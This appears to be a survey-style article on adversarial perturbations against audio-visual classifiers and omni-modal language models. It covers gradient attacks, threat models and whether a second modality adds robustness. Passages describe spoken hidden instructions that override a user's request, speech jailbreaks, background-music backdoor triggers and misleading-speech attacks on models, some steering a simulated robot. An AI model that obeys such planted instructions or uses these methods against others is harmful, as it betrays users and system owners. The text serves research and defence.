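# Audio-visual adversarial attacks on multimodal models and the defences against them

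## How audio-visual models work and what an attack on one is

An audio-visual model is a machine-learning model that uses both sound and video to produce one output. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Simpler models sort clips into categories such as "playing the violin" or "chopping wood", while larger ones are language models that answer questions about a film and its soundtrack. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the sound, the video or both, designed to make such a model fail while staying within a stated limit. This limit, called the budget and written ε, is usually meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice.

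Work on these perturbations began with still images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image classifiers fail by adding patterns that people could hardly see, and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". They also found that a pattern computed for one network often fooled another with a different structure or training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a method that needed much less computation. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcriptions at random for each, and got the network to output the chosen phrase every time. The same technique made it transcribe sentences from classical music and silence from real speech.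 Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, then attacked the sound and the picture of a single model together. Pictures still dominate the research. Of the 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

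### From a clip to an answer

In a ten-second clip of someone playing the violin, the sound is a list of numbers, each one a sample of the waveform. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the list has 160,000 entries. The video is a series of frames, and each frame is a grid of pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a frame of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 numbers. An attacker can change any of these numbers.

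Tian and Xu's classifier is about as simple as an audio-visual model gets. An audio encoder, a network that slides small filters along the waveform, condenses the sound into a feature vector fₐ. A visual encoder, here the standard image network ResNet, condenses a frame from the clip into a second vector fᵥ. The model then joins the two vectors end to end, a step called fusion. A final layer computes a score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second clips in 27 categories of human activity, Tian and Xu measured a clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with) of 72.4%. A model using only the video reached 66.1%, and one using only the sound reached 36.0%.

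The last layer of this network is a weighted sum, so the score for "violin" has the form

wₐ·fₐ + wᵥ·fᵥ + b

where wₐ and wᵥ are the weights for the sound features and the picture features, and b is a constant. Nothing in the sum compares the two halves. If a perturbation pushes the sound half far enough down, the total falls, even though the picture still shows a violin.

An audio-visual language model generates text rather than choosing from a fixed list of categories, so its encoders must turn sound and video into a form that a language model can process alongside words. *OmniSIFT* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, describes the usual design. Each modality has its own encoder, followed by a projector, a small network that maps the features to the width of the language model's internal vectors. This produces a sequence of visual tokens Zᵥ and a sequence of audio tokens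 Zₐ, where each token is one vector. The model groups both sequences into two-second chunks to keep them aligned in time, so the violin clip becomes five chunks.

*VideoLLaMA 2* (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that resizes a fixed number of video frames to 336 by 336 pixels and passes them one at a time through CLIP, an image encoder already trained by other researchers. A connector then merges features that are close together in space and time. In the paper's comparison of connector designs, the chosen version reduced eight frames to 576 tokens. The model converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each of 128 frequency bands holds over time. An audio encoder named BEATs processes the spectrogram, and two further layers adapt the result for the language model. The audio and visual branches run independently, so the language model is the first component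 to process sound and images together.

More recent systems compress audio to different degrees. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that computes a spectrogram column every 10 milliseconds and then shortens the sequence sixteenfold, to 6.25 audio tokens a second. The violin clip comes to about 62 audio tokens, each covering 160 milliseconds, or 2,560 samples. The model interleaves the audio tokens with the video tokens and inserts timestamps as text so that it can relate events in the sound to events in the picture. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reduces its continuous audio features from 25 a second to one a second, or ten for the whole clip.

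Most models use a separate encoder for each modality, but some combine them. *OmniEncoder* (2026) puts the audio and visual tokens for each moment into one sequence and encodes them together, so the modalities mix before they reach the language model. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) gives each modality its own first and last encoder layers but shares the large middle part.

Two features of these models' design help an attacker. First, the encoders often come from earlier projects on images or sound alone, and Jain and colleagues argue that they still have their old weaknesses in the new model, so that an image altered to fool CLIP can pass misleading features to everything downstream. Second, sound and pixel values vary almost continuously. Unlike a written word, an audio sample or a pixel can be changed very slightly, and an attacker can use calculus to work out whether to raise or lower it.

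### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let F be the model, xₐ the sound, xᵥ the video and y the correct answer. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is; training makes it small. An attacker looks for two perturbations, δₐ for the sound and δᵥ for the video, that make it large:

maximise L(F(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ), y)

subject to ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ and ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer will do. In the targeted form, the attacker picks an answer y* and minimises L(F(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ), y*) under the same limits. The target y* is a category for a classifier and a piece of text for a language model, where the loss measures how improbable that text is under the model. The altered values must also stay within the valid range, so that no pixel is brighter than white and no audio sample exceeds what the file format can store.

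Setting εᵥ to zero gives a single-modality attack on the sound, and setting εₐ to zero gives one on the video. If both are above zero, the attack is joint. The budgets must be separate because εₐ limits changes in waveform amplitude and εᵥ limits changes in pixel brightness, so equal values do not mean equally noticeable changes.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a list of changes. The choice of norm determines which perturbations the budget allows. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 lets every sample move by up to 0.001. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total energy but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. If all 16,000 samples in a second of sound move by 0.001, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 0.126. With that ℓ2 budget, an attacker could instead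 move one sample by 0.126, which would sound like a click.

Some attacks search for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues took this approach, and Carlini and Wagner did the same for speech. Both papers report the amount of distortion needed, while studies of attacks with a fixed distortion budget report a success rate or an accuracy.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the field has no consensus on what adversarial robustness means for these models. A classifier that labels a violin "guitar" is wrong, but a language model can reword a correct caption without making an error. Some attacks also aim to produce a forbidden answer rather than a false one.

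### Why changes too small to notice can matter

A model simple enough to work by hand shows how a budget of 0.001 can be plenty. Suppose that it multiplies each of the 16,000 samples in one second of sound by a weight, adds up the products and answers "violin" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and this recording scores 0.1. An attacker lowers every sample that has a positive weight by 0.001 and raises every sample that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only 0.00001 on average, but all of them move it in the same direction:

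16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16

The score drops from 0.1 to −0.06, and the answer flips.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If each sample goes up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel. With weights that are all 0.01 in size, the typical shift is √16,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.0013, less than a hundredth of the shift an attacker achieves. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap in real networks that classify handwritten digits. Accuracy was still 51% with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's spread reduced it to zero.

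In the general form of the sum given by Goodfellow and colleagues, a budget of ε can move the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. This product grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at ε. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave in a largely linear way, and two years later *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then gave reason to doubt it. The paper computed exactly where networks stop being linear and found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie on the same linear piece. It also found that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The formula still explains how many tiny changes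 can add up, but it is doubtful as an account of what happens inside a deep network.

### Three ways to compute a perturbation

In a deep network, the effect of changing one input value depends on all the others, so an attacker cannot read directly from the weights which way to change each value. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which lists, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradient in a single backward pass.

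The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest attack of this kind. The attacker runs the clip through the model, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, discards everything except the signs, and moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Tian and Xu apply it to both modalities. With ∇ₐL for the gradient with respect to the sound and ∇ᵥL for the gradient with respect to the video, the altered inputs are

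xₐ′ = xₐ + εₐ · sign(∇ₐL)

xᵥ′ = xᵥ + εᵥ · sign(∇ᵥL)

Both gradients are of the same loss, and each depends on both the sound and the picture. For a linear model like the one in the violin example, this step is the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen answer and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

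A deep network bends, and a direction that is right at the starting point may be wrong a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is plain clipping. Say the budget is 0.001 and the step 0.00025. A sample that starts at its original value and moves up at every step reaches the edge after four; a fifth step would take it to 0.00125, and the projection returns it to 0.001. In a joint attack the sound and the video each have their own projection.

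PGD can start from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it repeatedly and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used restarts to test how much the result depends on the starting point. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two sets of small images and does not rule out rare, stronger perturbations that a gradient-based search would miss. Adversarial training uses the same search for the inner maximization in its min-max objective.

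PGD has a weakness when the attacker has to work on a stand-in for the real target. A perturbation can fit the quirks of one network so closely that it fails on another. The momentum iterative method, MIM, addresses this by keeping a running total of past gradients. As Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set it out, the attacker divides the budget by the number of steps to get α and then repeats two updates:

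gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The denominator ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, and dividing by it puts every step on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the running total to keep from earlier steps. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one sample is +0.3 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. PGD would reverse direction at the second step, but MIM keeps increasing the sample because its running total is +0.2. With μ at 0, MIM uses only the current gradient and becomes FGSM in small steps, which is essentially PGD without the random start.

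Dong and colleagues tested the difference on image classifiers. They computed perturbations on one network, Inception v3, and fed the altered images to other networks. A perturbation's success on a model it was not made for is called transfer. The last column shows results for a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models to make it harder to fool.

| Success rate (%) | Inception v3 (attacked directly) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Hardened Inception v3 |
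|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| FGSM in small steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| MIM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.1 |

Attacks that take several small steps fool the network under attack more often than a single-step attack does, but they fool other networks less often. Adding momentum to the small steps keeps the perfect success rate on the attacked network and roughly doubles the success rate on others. All three methods are still standard, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses them as the starting point for a newer attack.

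### How loud a perturbation is

Many papers give the size of an audio perturbation in decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For power, the value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise has a hundredth of the signal's power. At 0 dB the two have equal power, and the noise is easy to hear.

A common version is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, SI-SNR. It splits the altered sound into a part s that is a scaled copy of the original and a remainder e, and compares their energies:

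SI-SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖s‖² / ‖e‖²)

Because of the split, changing the volume of the whole file does not change the SI-SNR. A higher SI-SNR means a quieter perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. Their figures are negative, and a lower number means a quieter perturbation, whereas a higher SI-SNR does. Their average was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about 3% as high as the recording's. They likened this difference to the one between a quiet room and a person talking. Because their measure compares peaks and SI-SNR compares power, converting −31 dB into an SI-SNR requires the waveforms.

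Neither number measures whether a listener would notice the perturbation. A loud sound masks a quieter one close to it in pitch. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used this effect to hide the perturbation under the speech. The attack kept a 100% success rate on whole target sentences, and a study with human listeners supported the claim that people could not hear the change.

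### What the attacker knows and can reach

FGSM, PGD and MIM are white-box attacks, which means they need a copy of the model with its weights to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can send many altered inputs to the model and learn from its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without knowing its parameters or structure, and got the label they wanted in 87% of attempts by changing only the least significant bits of some samples. White-box results are more useful to a developer who wants to know the worst case, while black-box results better indicate what a stranger could do to a commercial model behind an interface. Jain and colleagues count 36 of their 65 works as black-box and 16 as white-box.

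Access to the input matters as much as access to the model. An attacker who uploads a video file controls every sample and every pixel, and can mount a joint attack. With only a loudspeaker in the same room as a voice assistant, an attacker controls part of the sound and none of the picture. Echoes, other noises and the microphone also distort the perturbation before it reaches the model. Carlini and Wagner assumed that the file reached the network unaltered. Qin and colleagues built perturbations that survived a realistic simulation of a room, though this falls short of showing that they work when played through the air.

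Computing a perturbation also takes time. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on one graphics processor for a single recording, or a few minutes each when they computed ten in parallel. That is fast enough for a file prepared in advance, but not for live speech, where the attacker does not know what the speaker will say next. A universal perturbation avoids this delay. The attacker searches once for a single δ that raises the average loss over many recordings, then adds it to any new input. This search is harder because the same δ has to work on inputs that have not been recorded yet.

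### Failures with other causes

Several other problems produce the same symptoms as an adversarial perturbation. One is random corruption, as when traffic drowns out part of a street interview and the model mishears a word. Nobody chose this noise, and its effects on the model's output tend to cancel out, so a model can cope with a good deal of it and still fail under a far smaller change that somebody has computed.

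A hidden instruction works because language models follow commands. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a downloaded video whose soundtrack tells the assistant to do something else. The model may transcribe every word correctly and still fail, because it follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. With a harmful request, the attacker is the user, who reads aloud a question that the model would refuse in writing, hoping that its safety training does not carry over to speech. Attempts to get past safety training are called jailbreaks.

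An attacker plants a backdoor before the model is in use. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give the example of background music as a trigger. The attacker adds the music to some of the training clips and labels them all with one chosen answer. The trained model performs normally on clean clips but gives the attacker's answer whenever the music plays. The attacker needs access to the training data or the training process to plant the backdoor, but afterwards can trigger it with the music alone, without using gradients.

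These categories overlap because a perturbation is a method, while most of the others are goals. A targeted perturbation can carry an instruction that no listener would hear, or make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Wen and colleagues define a jailbreak as an altered recording that stays within ε of an original. This definition covers perturbations but excludes a request that someone simply speaks, because there is no original for it to stay close to. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by goal. They count 20 works on attacks that cause wrong answers, 21 on getting past safety training, 14 on taking control of the model's behaviour and 11 on corrupting its training, with one work in two of the groups.

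## Whether a second modality protects a model

Many engineers expect a model that both hears and sees to be harder to fool than one that does only one of these. The argument for this, often called the redundancy argument, has three premises:

1. Sound and picture carry overlapping information, so either one is often enough to identify an event.
2. The attacker corrupts only one of them.
3. The model gives the clean one enough weight to overrule the corrupted one.

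If all of this holds, the model still answers correctly. Human perception offers some support for this, since people follow speech in a noisy room better when they can see the speaker's lips. But seeing the lips can also mislead them. Tian and Xu point to the McGurk effect, in which people who hear one speech sound while seeing the lip movements for another perceive a third sound that nobody produced.

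### How much the modalities overlap

Researchers can estimate the overlap between modalities by training a separate model on each one and another on all of them. Tian and Xu did this on MIT-MUSIC, a set of solo performances on 11 instruments. Accuracy was 59.62% with sound alone, 81.73% with the picture alone, and 88.46% with both. Guessing would give about 9%, so each modality contains a good deal of information about the instrument.

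Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, made the same comparison with three modalities and found that the overlap varies widely between tasks. On KITTI, a driving dataset, models detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera image, depth from a laser scanner and depth from a stereo camera. For cars, models using a single input scored between 87.0 and 92.9 in average precision, a detection measure with a maximum of 100, and a model using all three scored 93.5. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, a model using the best single input identified 19.0% of actions and one using all three identified 30.2%. Removing any one of the three lowered accuracy by between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points, so even a perfect defence that discarded the corrupted input would lose that much.

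Overlap in the data also makes it hard to tell whether a model combines its inputs. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) points out that some audio-visual questions can be answered without the sound because the visual evidence is strong. A high score on such questions is no evidence that the model would use the sound if the picture were corrupted.

### Whether the attacker is limited to one modality

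Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that a second modality protects systems with separate sensors, because the sensors do not usually fail at the same moment. This holds against an attacker who has only a loudspeaker, but not against one who uploads a whole video file.

Separate inputs may share a source. One of the EPIC-Kitchens inputs is optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves between frames, which software computes from the video. An attacker who alters the video would normally disturb the flow as well. Most of the experiments below corrupt only one modality, as the redundancy argument assumes, so they test that argument under favourable conditions.

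### One corrupted modality against one clean one

Tian and Xu attacked the classifier described in the previous section, which received six seconds of sound and the middle video frame from those six seconds. They trained and tested it separately on MIT-MUSIC (520 videos, 104 of them in the test set) and Kinetics-Sounds (15,516 clips, 3,103 of them in the test set). They used FGSM and ten-step versions of PGD and MIM, all with ℓ∞ budgets.

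| Accuracy (%) | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, FGSM | 50.00 | 25.00 | 15.38 |
| MIT-MUSIC, PGD | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| MIT-MUSIC, MIM | 6.73 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, FGSM | 33.38 | 15.08 | 8.18 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, PGD | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, MIM | 3.87 | 1.55 | 0.32 |

When MIM changed only the sound on MIT-MUSIC, the combined model's accuracy fell from 88.46% to 6.73%, or from 92 of the 104 clips to 7. The model that used only the picture got 85 clips right, so adding sound gained 7 clips on clean data and lost 78 under attack. Attacking only the picture reduced the combined model's accuracy to 1.92%, while the sound-only model scored 59.62%. On both datasets, even FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks, pushed the combined model's accuracy below that of the model that used only the clean modality.

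The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Another table in the paper, for MIM with both budgets at 0.06, lists 20.19% for the attack on MIT-MUSIC sound instead of 6.73%, though both figures are far below 81.73%. The result was similar at the same budget on a third dataset, AVE, which has 4,143 videos in 28 categories. Accuracy there dropped from 70.40% to 15.17% under the attack on sound, while a picture-only model scored 65.17%. The combined model is more accurate than the single-modality models on clean clips but falls behind them as the perturbation grows.

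Tian and Xu then compared five fusion methods under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC to see whether a different one would help. The simplest adds the two feature vectors, and concatenation joins them end to end. FiLM computes a scaling factor and an offset from the sound features and applies them to the picture features. The two gated methods turn each modality's features into factors between 0 and 1, multiply the other modality's features by them, and either add or join the results.

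| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

Concatenation held up best. Tian and Xu took this to mean that more interaction between the modalities during fusion might weaken a model. The table only partly supports this. A plain sum, in which neither modality scales the other, falls to 3.85% under the joint attack, while gated concatenation, which allows such scaling, keeps 13.46%. In both concatenation methods, sound and picture reach the last layer in separate positions, each with its own weights. These two methods differ by only two clips under the joint attack. None of the fusion methods supports the redundancy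 argument, because even the best result with the sound attacked, 51.92%, is 30 points below what the picture alone achieves.

### One corrupted modality against two clean ones

When two modalities disagree, a model has no majority to follow. Yang, Lin and colleagues used three inputs and attacked only one at a time, so the other two could form a majority. On EPIC-Kitchens, the model had to name a verb and a noun for each action from the frames, the optical flow and the sound. On KITTI, it had to find objects on the road. On CMU-MOSI, a set of 93 video reviews of films cut into short segments, it had to tell positive from negative opinions using the speaker's face, voice and words. They attacked with ten-step PGD, except on text, where they replaced one word per sentence.

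The table gives results for models that concatenate features. The last column gives the performance of a model that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained without the attacked input, which is roughly what the full model could have achieved by ignoring that input.

| Task (score on clean data) | Attacked input | Full model under attack | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy (30.2) | Frames | 0.0 | 21.9 |
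| | Motion | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, average precision for cars (93.5) | Camera | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, two-way accuracy (79.8) | Sound | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The KITTI result is the strongest evidence against the argument that redundant inputs protect a model. The three inputs overlap almost completely, but an attack that changed only the laser depth cut the score for cars from 93.5 to 1.6. The two clean inputs still contained the information needed for a right answer, and the model did not use it. On CMU-MOSI, replacing one word per sentence lowered the model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

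These attacks used full knowledge of the model, but attacks with less knowledge also worked. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier for a single modality on top of the same feature extractor, computed a perturbation against that classifier, and fed the result to the three-input model. Action accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens was between 0.1% and 0.4%. The attacker needed the encoder, but not knowledge of how the model fused its features or what the other two inputs contained. An attacker could realistically have this access when a developer has built a model on a public encoder. The researchers also perturbed one feature vector directly, after the encoder and before fusion, and accuracy again fell to zero, which a better encoder alone would not have prevented.

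### Why the clean evidence loses

One attacked modality can outweigh two clean ones. Suppose a model classifies a clip of a violin as "violin" or "guitar", and each of its three modalities produces a score for each class. Call the violin score minus the guitar score the modality's margin. The two clean modalities have margins of +3 each, and the attacker has pushed the third to −7. If the model adds the raw scores, as a last layer on concatenated features does, the total margin is 3 + 3 − 7 = −1, and the model answers "guitar". Because raw scores are unbounded, one modality can outweigh any number of others if the attacker can push its margin far enough.

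Probabilities, unlike margins, cannot fall below zero. A margin of +3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for the violin. If two clean modalities each give the violin 0.95 and the attacked one gives it 0.02, the average is 0.64 and the model still answers "violin". Lowering the attacked probability to zero would only reduce the average to 0.63. With just one clean modality, the average of 0.95 and 0.02 is 0.485, and the model answers "guitar".

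The general condition is easy to derive. With k modalities, one of them driven to zero and the others giving the right class an average probability p, the right class wins only if

(k − 1) · p / k > 1/2, which means p > k / (2(k − 1))

With three modalities, p must exceed 0.75. With two, p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. So if a model uses only sound and picture and weights them equally, the clean modality cannot override one that the attacker fully controls, however confident its prediction is.

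Yang, Lin and colleagues tested mean fusion, which they describe as a kind of soft voting, and it scored 0.0% on EPIC-Kitchens actions under every single-input attack. On that task it averaged raw scores, so its failure is expected from the example and is not evidence against averaging probabilities.

Another of their experiments gives more support to the redundancy argument. They gave a model several frames from one clip in UCF-101, a set of action videos, and attacked a single frame. A network that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs fell from 72.4% to 46.9% with two frames, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% with five. The four clean frames were nearly identical, which is about as much redundancy as a model can get, yet a network that joined the five frames before extracting any features fell from 70.9% to 22.5%. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that in early fusion the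 attacked input interferes with feature extraction from the clean ones. On CMU-MOSI, too, a transformer that mixed video, sound and text early did worse under attack than a late-fusion model, scoring 15.9% against 56.9% when the sound was attacked. Audio-visual language models mix audio and visual tokens through many layers, so they may not get the protection that late averaging provides.

### Modality bias

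The two-class example leaves open how far an attacker with a limited budget can push a margin. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, worked this out for models that concatenate features and apply a linear layer. For an attack on the sound alone, the smallest perturbation that can change the answer satisfies

‖δₐ‖₂ ≥ (cₐζₐ + cᵥζᵥ + β) / (cₐτₐ)

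Here ζₐ and ζᵥ are the margins by which the sound and picture features favour the right class over its closest rival. The factors cₐ and cᵥ measure how heavily the last layer weights each margin, and β is a constant. The numerator is the right class's total lead. The quantity τₐ is the most that the sound margin can change per unit of change in the sound, so cₐτₐ is the fastest rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead by altering the sound.

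Suppose that sound and picture each contribute 3 to the lead, that β is zero, and that the rate is 12 for sound and 3 for picture. A change to the sound alone cannot alter the answer if its ℓ2 norm is below 6/12 = 0.5. For the picture alone, the limit is 6/3 = 2. For an attack on both, the denominator becomes √(12² + 3²), about 12.4, and the limit is 0.485. This is only slightly below the limit for sound alone, so almost all of the weakness comes from the sound. These limits are lower bounds, so any smaller perturbation must fail, but a larger one will not necessarily succeed.

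Modality bias, a model's reliance on one modality at the expense of the others, makes both parts of this fraction worse. Once the easier modality gives good answers during training, the network gets little signal to learn from the other, whose margin stays small. The last layer also weights the easier modality more heavily, which magnifies the effect of any damage to it. If that modality is also the more fragile one, an attacker can fool the model by perturbing it alone.

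Yang, Wei and colleagues tested a model with a clean accuracy of 64.3% on Kinetics-Sounds. PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 reduced accuracy to 61.6% when applied to the video and to 11.0% when applied to the sound. The same budget does not make attacks on the two modalities equally strong, so the results with one modality withheld are a useful check. They also showed that the model depended more on sound, with accuracy falling to 48.0% without the video and 23.0% without the sound. The model did worse with attacked sound than with no sound.

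The bias comes from the trained network, not from sound itself. Tian and Xu's network, trained on the same dataset, depended more on the picture, and attacks on the picture reduced its accuracy more. Bias can also look like robustness, because a model that doesn't use the soundtrack is immune to attacks on it. Tian and Xu noticed this in one of the defences they tested, and proposed a measure called relative improvement that also counts accuracy on clean clips.

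### When a second modality helps

Whether a second modality protects a model depends on which single-modality model it is compared with. Adding sound to a picture-only model makes it vulnerable to attacks on the soundtrack, while adding a picture to a sound-only model gives it some clean evidence when the sound is attacked. In Tian and Xu's results for MIM with budgets of 0.06, the combined model scored 20.19% on MIT-MUSIC and 11.18% on Kinetics-Sounds when the sound was attacked, while the sound-only model scored 0.00% and 0.10%. When the picture was attacked, the combined model scored about four to five points higher than the picture-only model. These gains still leave accuracy far too low to be useful, and Yang, Lin and colleagues found no significant advantage of this kind on EPIC-Kitchens or KITTI.

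Tian and Xu also report a case in which integration helped even though both modalities were attacked. Under joint FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, the combined model scored 15.38%, against 11.54% for the attacked picture-only model and 0.00% for the attacked sound-only one. One corrupted modality can apparently still support another, perhaps because a single crude step does not push both far enough toward the same wrong answer. But the lead over the picture-only model is only four clips out of 104. Under the same attack, the combined model scored lower than the picture-only model on Kinetics-Sounds (8.09% against 18.72%) and on AVE (8.71% against 17.66%). When MIM replaced FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, the combined model got nothing right, while the picture-only model stayed at 11.54%. The benefit therefore appeared with the weakest attack on the smallest dataset. Later work on stronger attacks, such as *Rethinking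 Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025), starts from the view that integration brings new vulnerabilities along with richer understanding.

### Tests on larger models

The classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards, and a large language model might handle conflicting evidence better. *SoundBreak* (2026) found that perturbing only the sound can still mislead models that take in audio, video and text. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested the redundancy argument without computing any perturbation. They mixed synthetic speech that named a wrong answer into the soundtrack and left the video unchanged. The speech was usually audible, so this attack is cruder than those above, but it also corrupts one modality and leaves the other clean.

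Results on the two benchmarks were very different. The first column of figures is for MMA-Bench questions about what is visible, and the second is for WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound.

| Accuracy (%), clean → with misleading speech | MMA-Bench, visual questions | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68 → 63.83 | 48.71 → 24.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88 → 86.93 | 55.72 → 24.87 |
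| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.25 → 96.49 | 69.27 → 37.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.11 → 96.96 | 67.13 → 51.74 |

On simple visual questions, the two Gemini models behave much as the redundancy argument predicts, but on WorldSense, Gemini 3.7 Flash loses almost half its accuracy. The WorldSense questions are harder, so the clean evidence favours the right answer less strongly. The speech also recited one of the answer options on WorldSense, whereas on MMA-Bench it only named an object. The results cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The meaning of the speech clearly matters, since random noise changed WorldSense accuracy by only about a third of a point in the two models that Chen and Ghadiyaram tested with it. An older model, PandaGPT, hardly changed on WorldSense under attack. They attribute this to poor speech recognition, which would make it similar to a classifier that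 ignores its soundtrack.

Corrupting both modalities harmed the weaker model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On visual questions, Qwen gave the attacker's answer 24.27% of the time with misleading speech alone, 50.34% with misleading on-screen text alone, and 83.13% when both named the same answer. Gemini stayed below 2% in all three conditions. On questions about the sound, Gemini gave the attacker's answer 1.67% of the time with speech, 2.60% with text, and 5.65% with both. In a robot simulation where Qwen had to choose a task, it chose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials with misleading speech, and in 140 of 200 when the camera image also contained matching text.

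Other recent work suggests that modality bias has persisted as models have grown. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 8,000 examples in which vision, sound and text disagreed, and most of the models followed the visual evidence. In vision, showing a thing influenced the models more than stating what it was, but in sound the statement had more influence, so a voice saying "this is a dog" counted for more than a bark. That would help explain why misleading speech is such an effective attack. *C³PO* (2026) reports a different bias, with models relying too much on text or sound and overlooking what the video shows. It also found a wide gap between people and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and smaller open models often collapsed when the modalities conflicted. Its examples came from Gemini and a language model judged the answers, so its exact scores deserve some caution.

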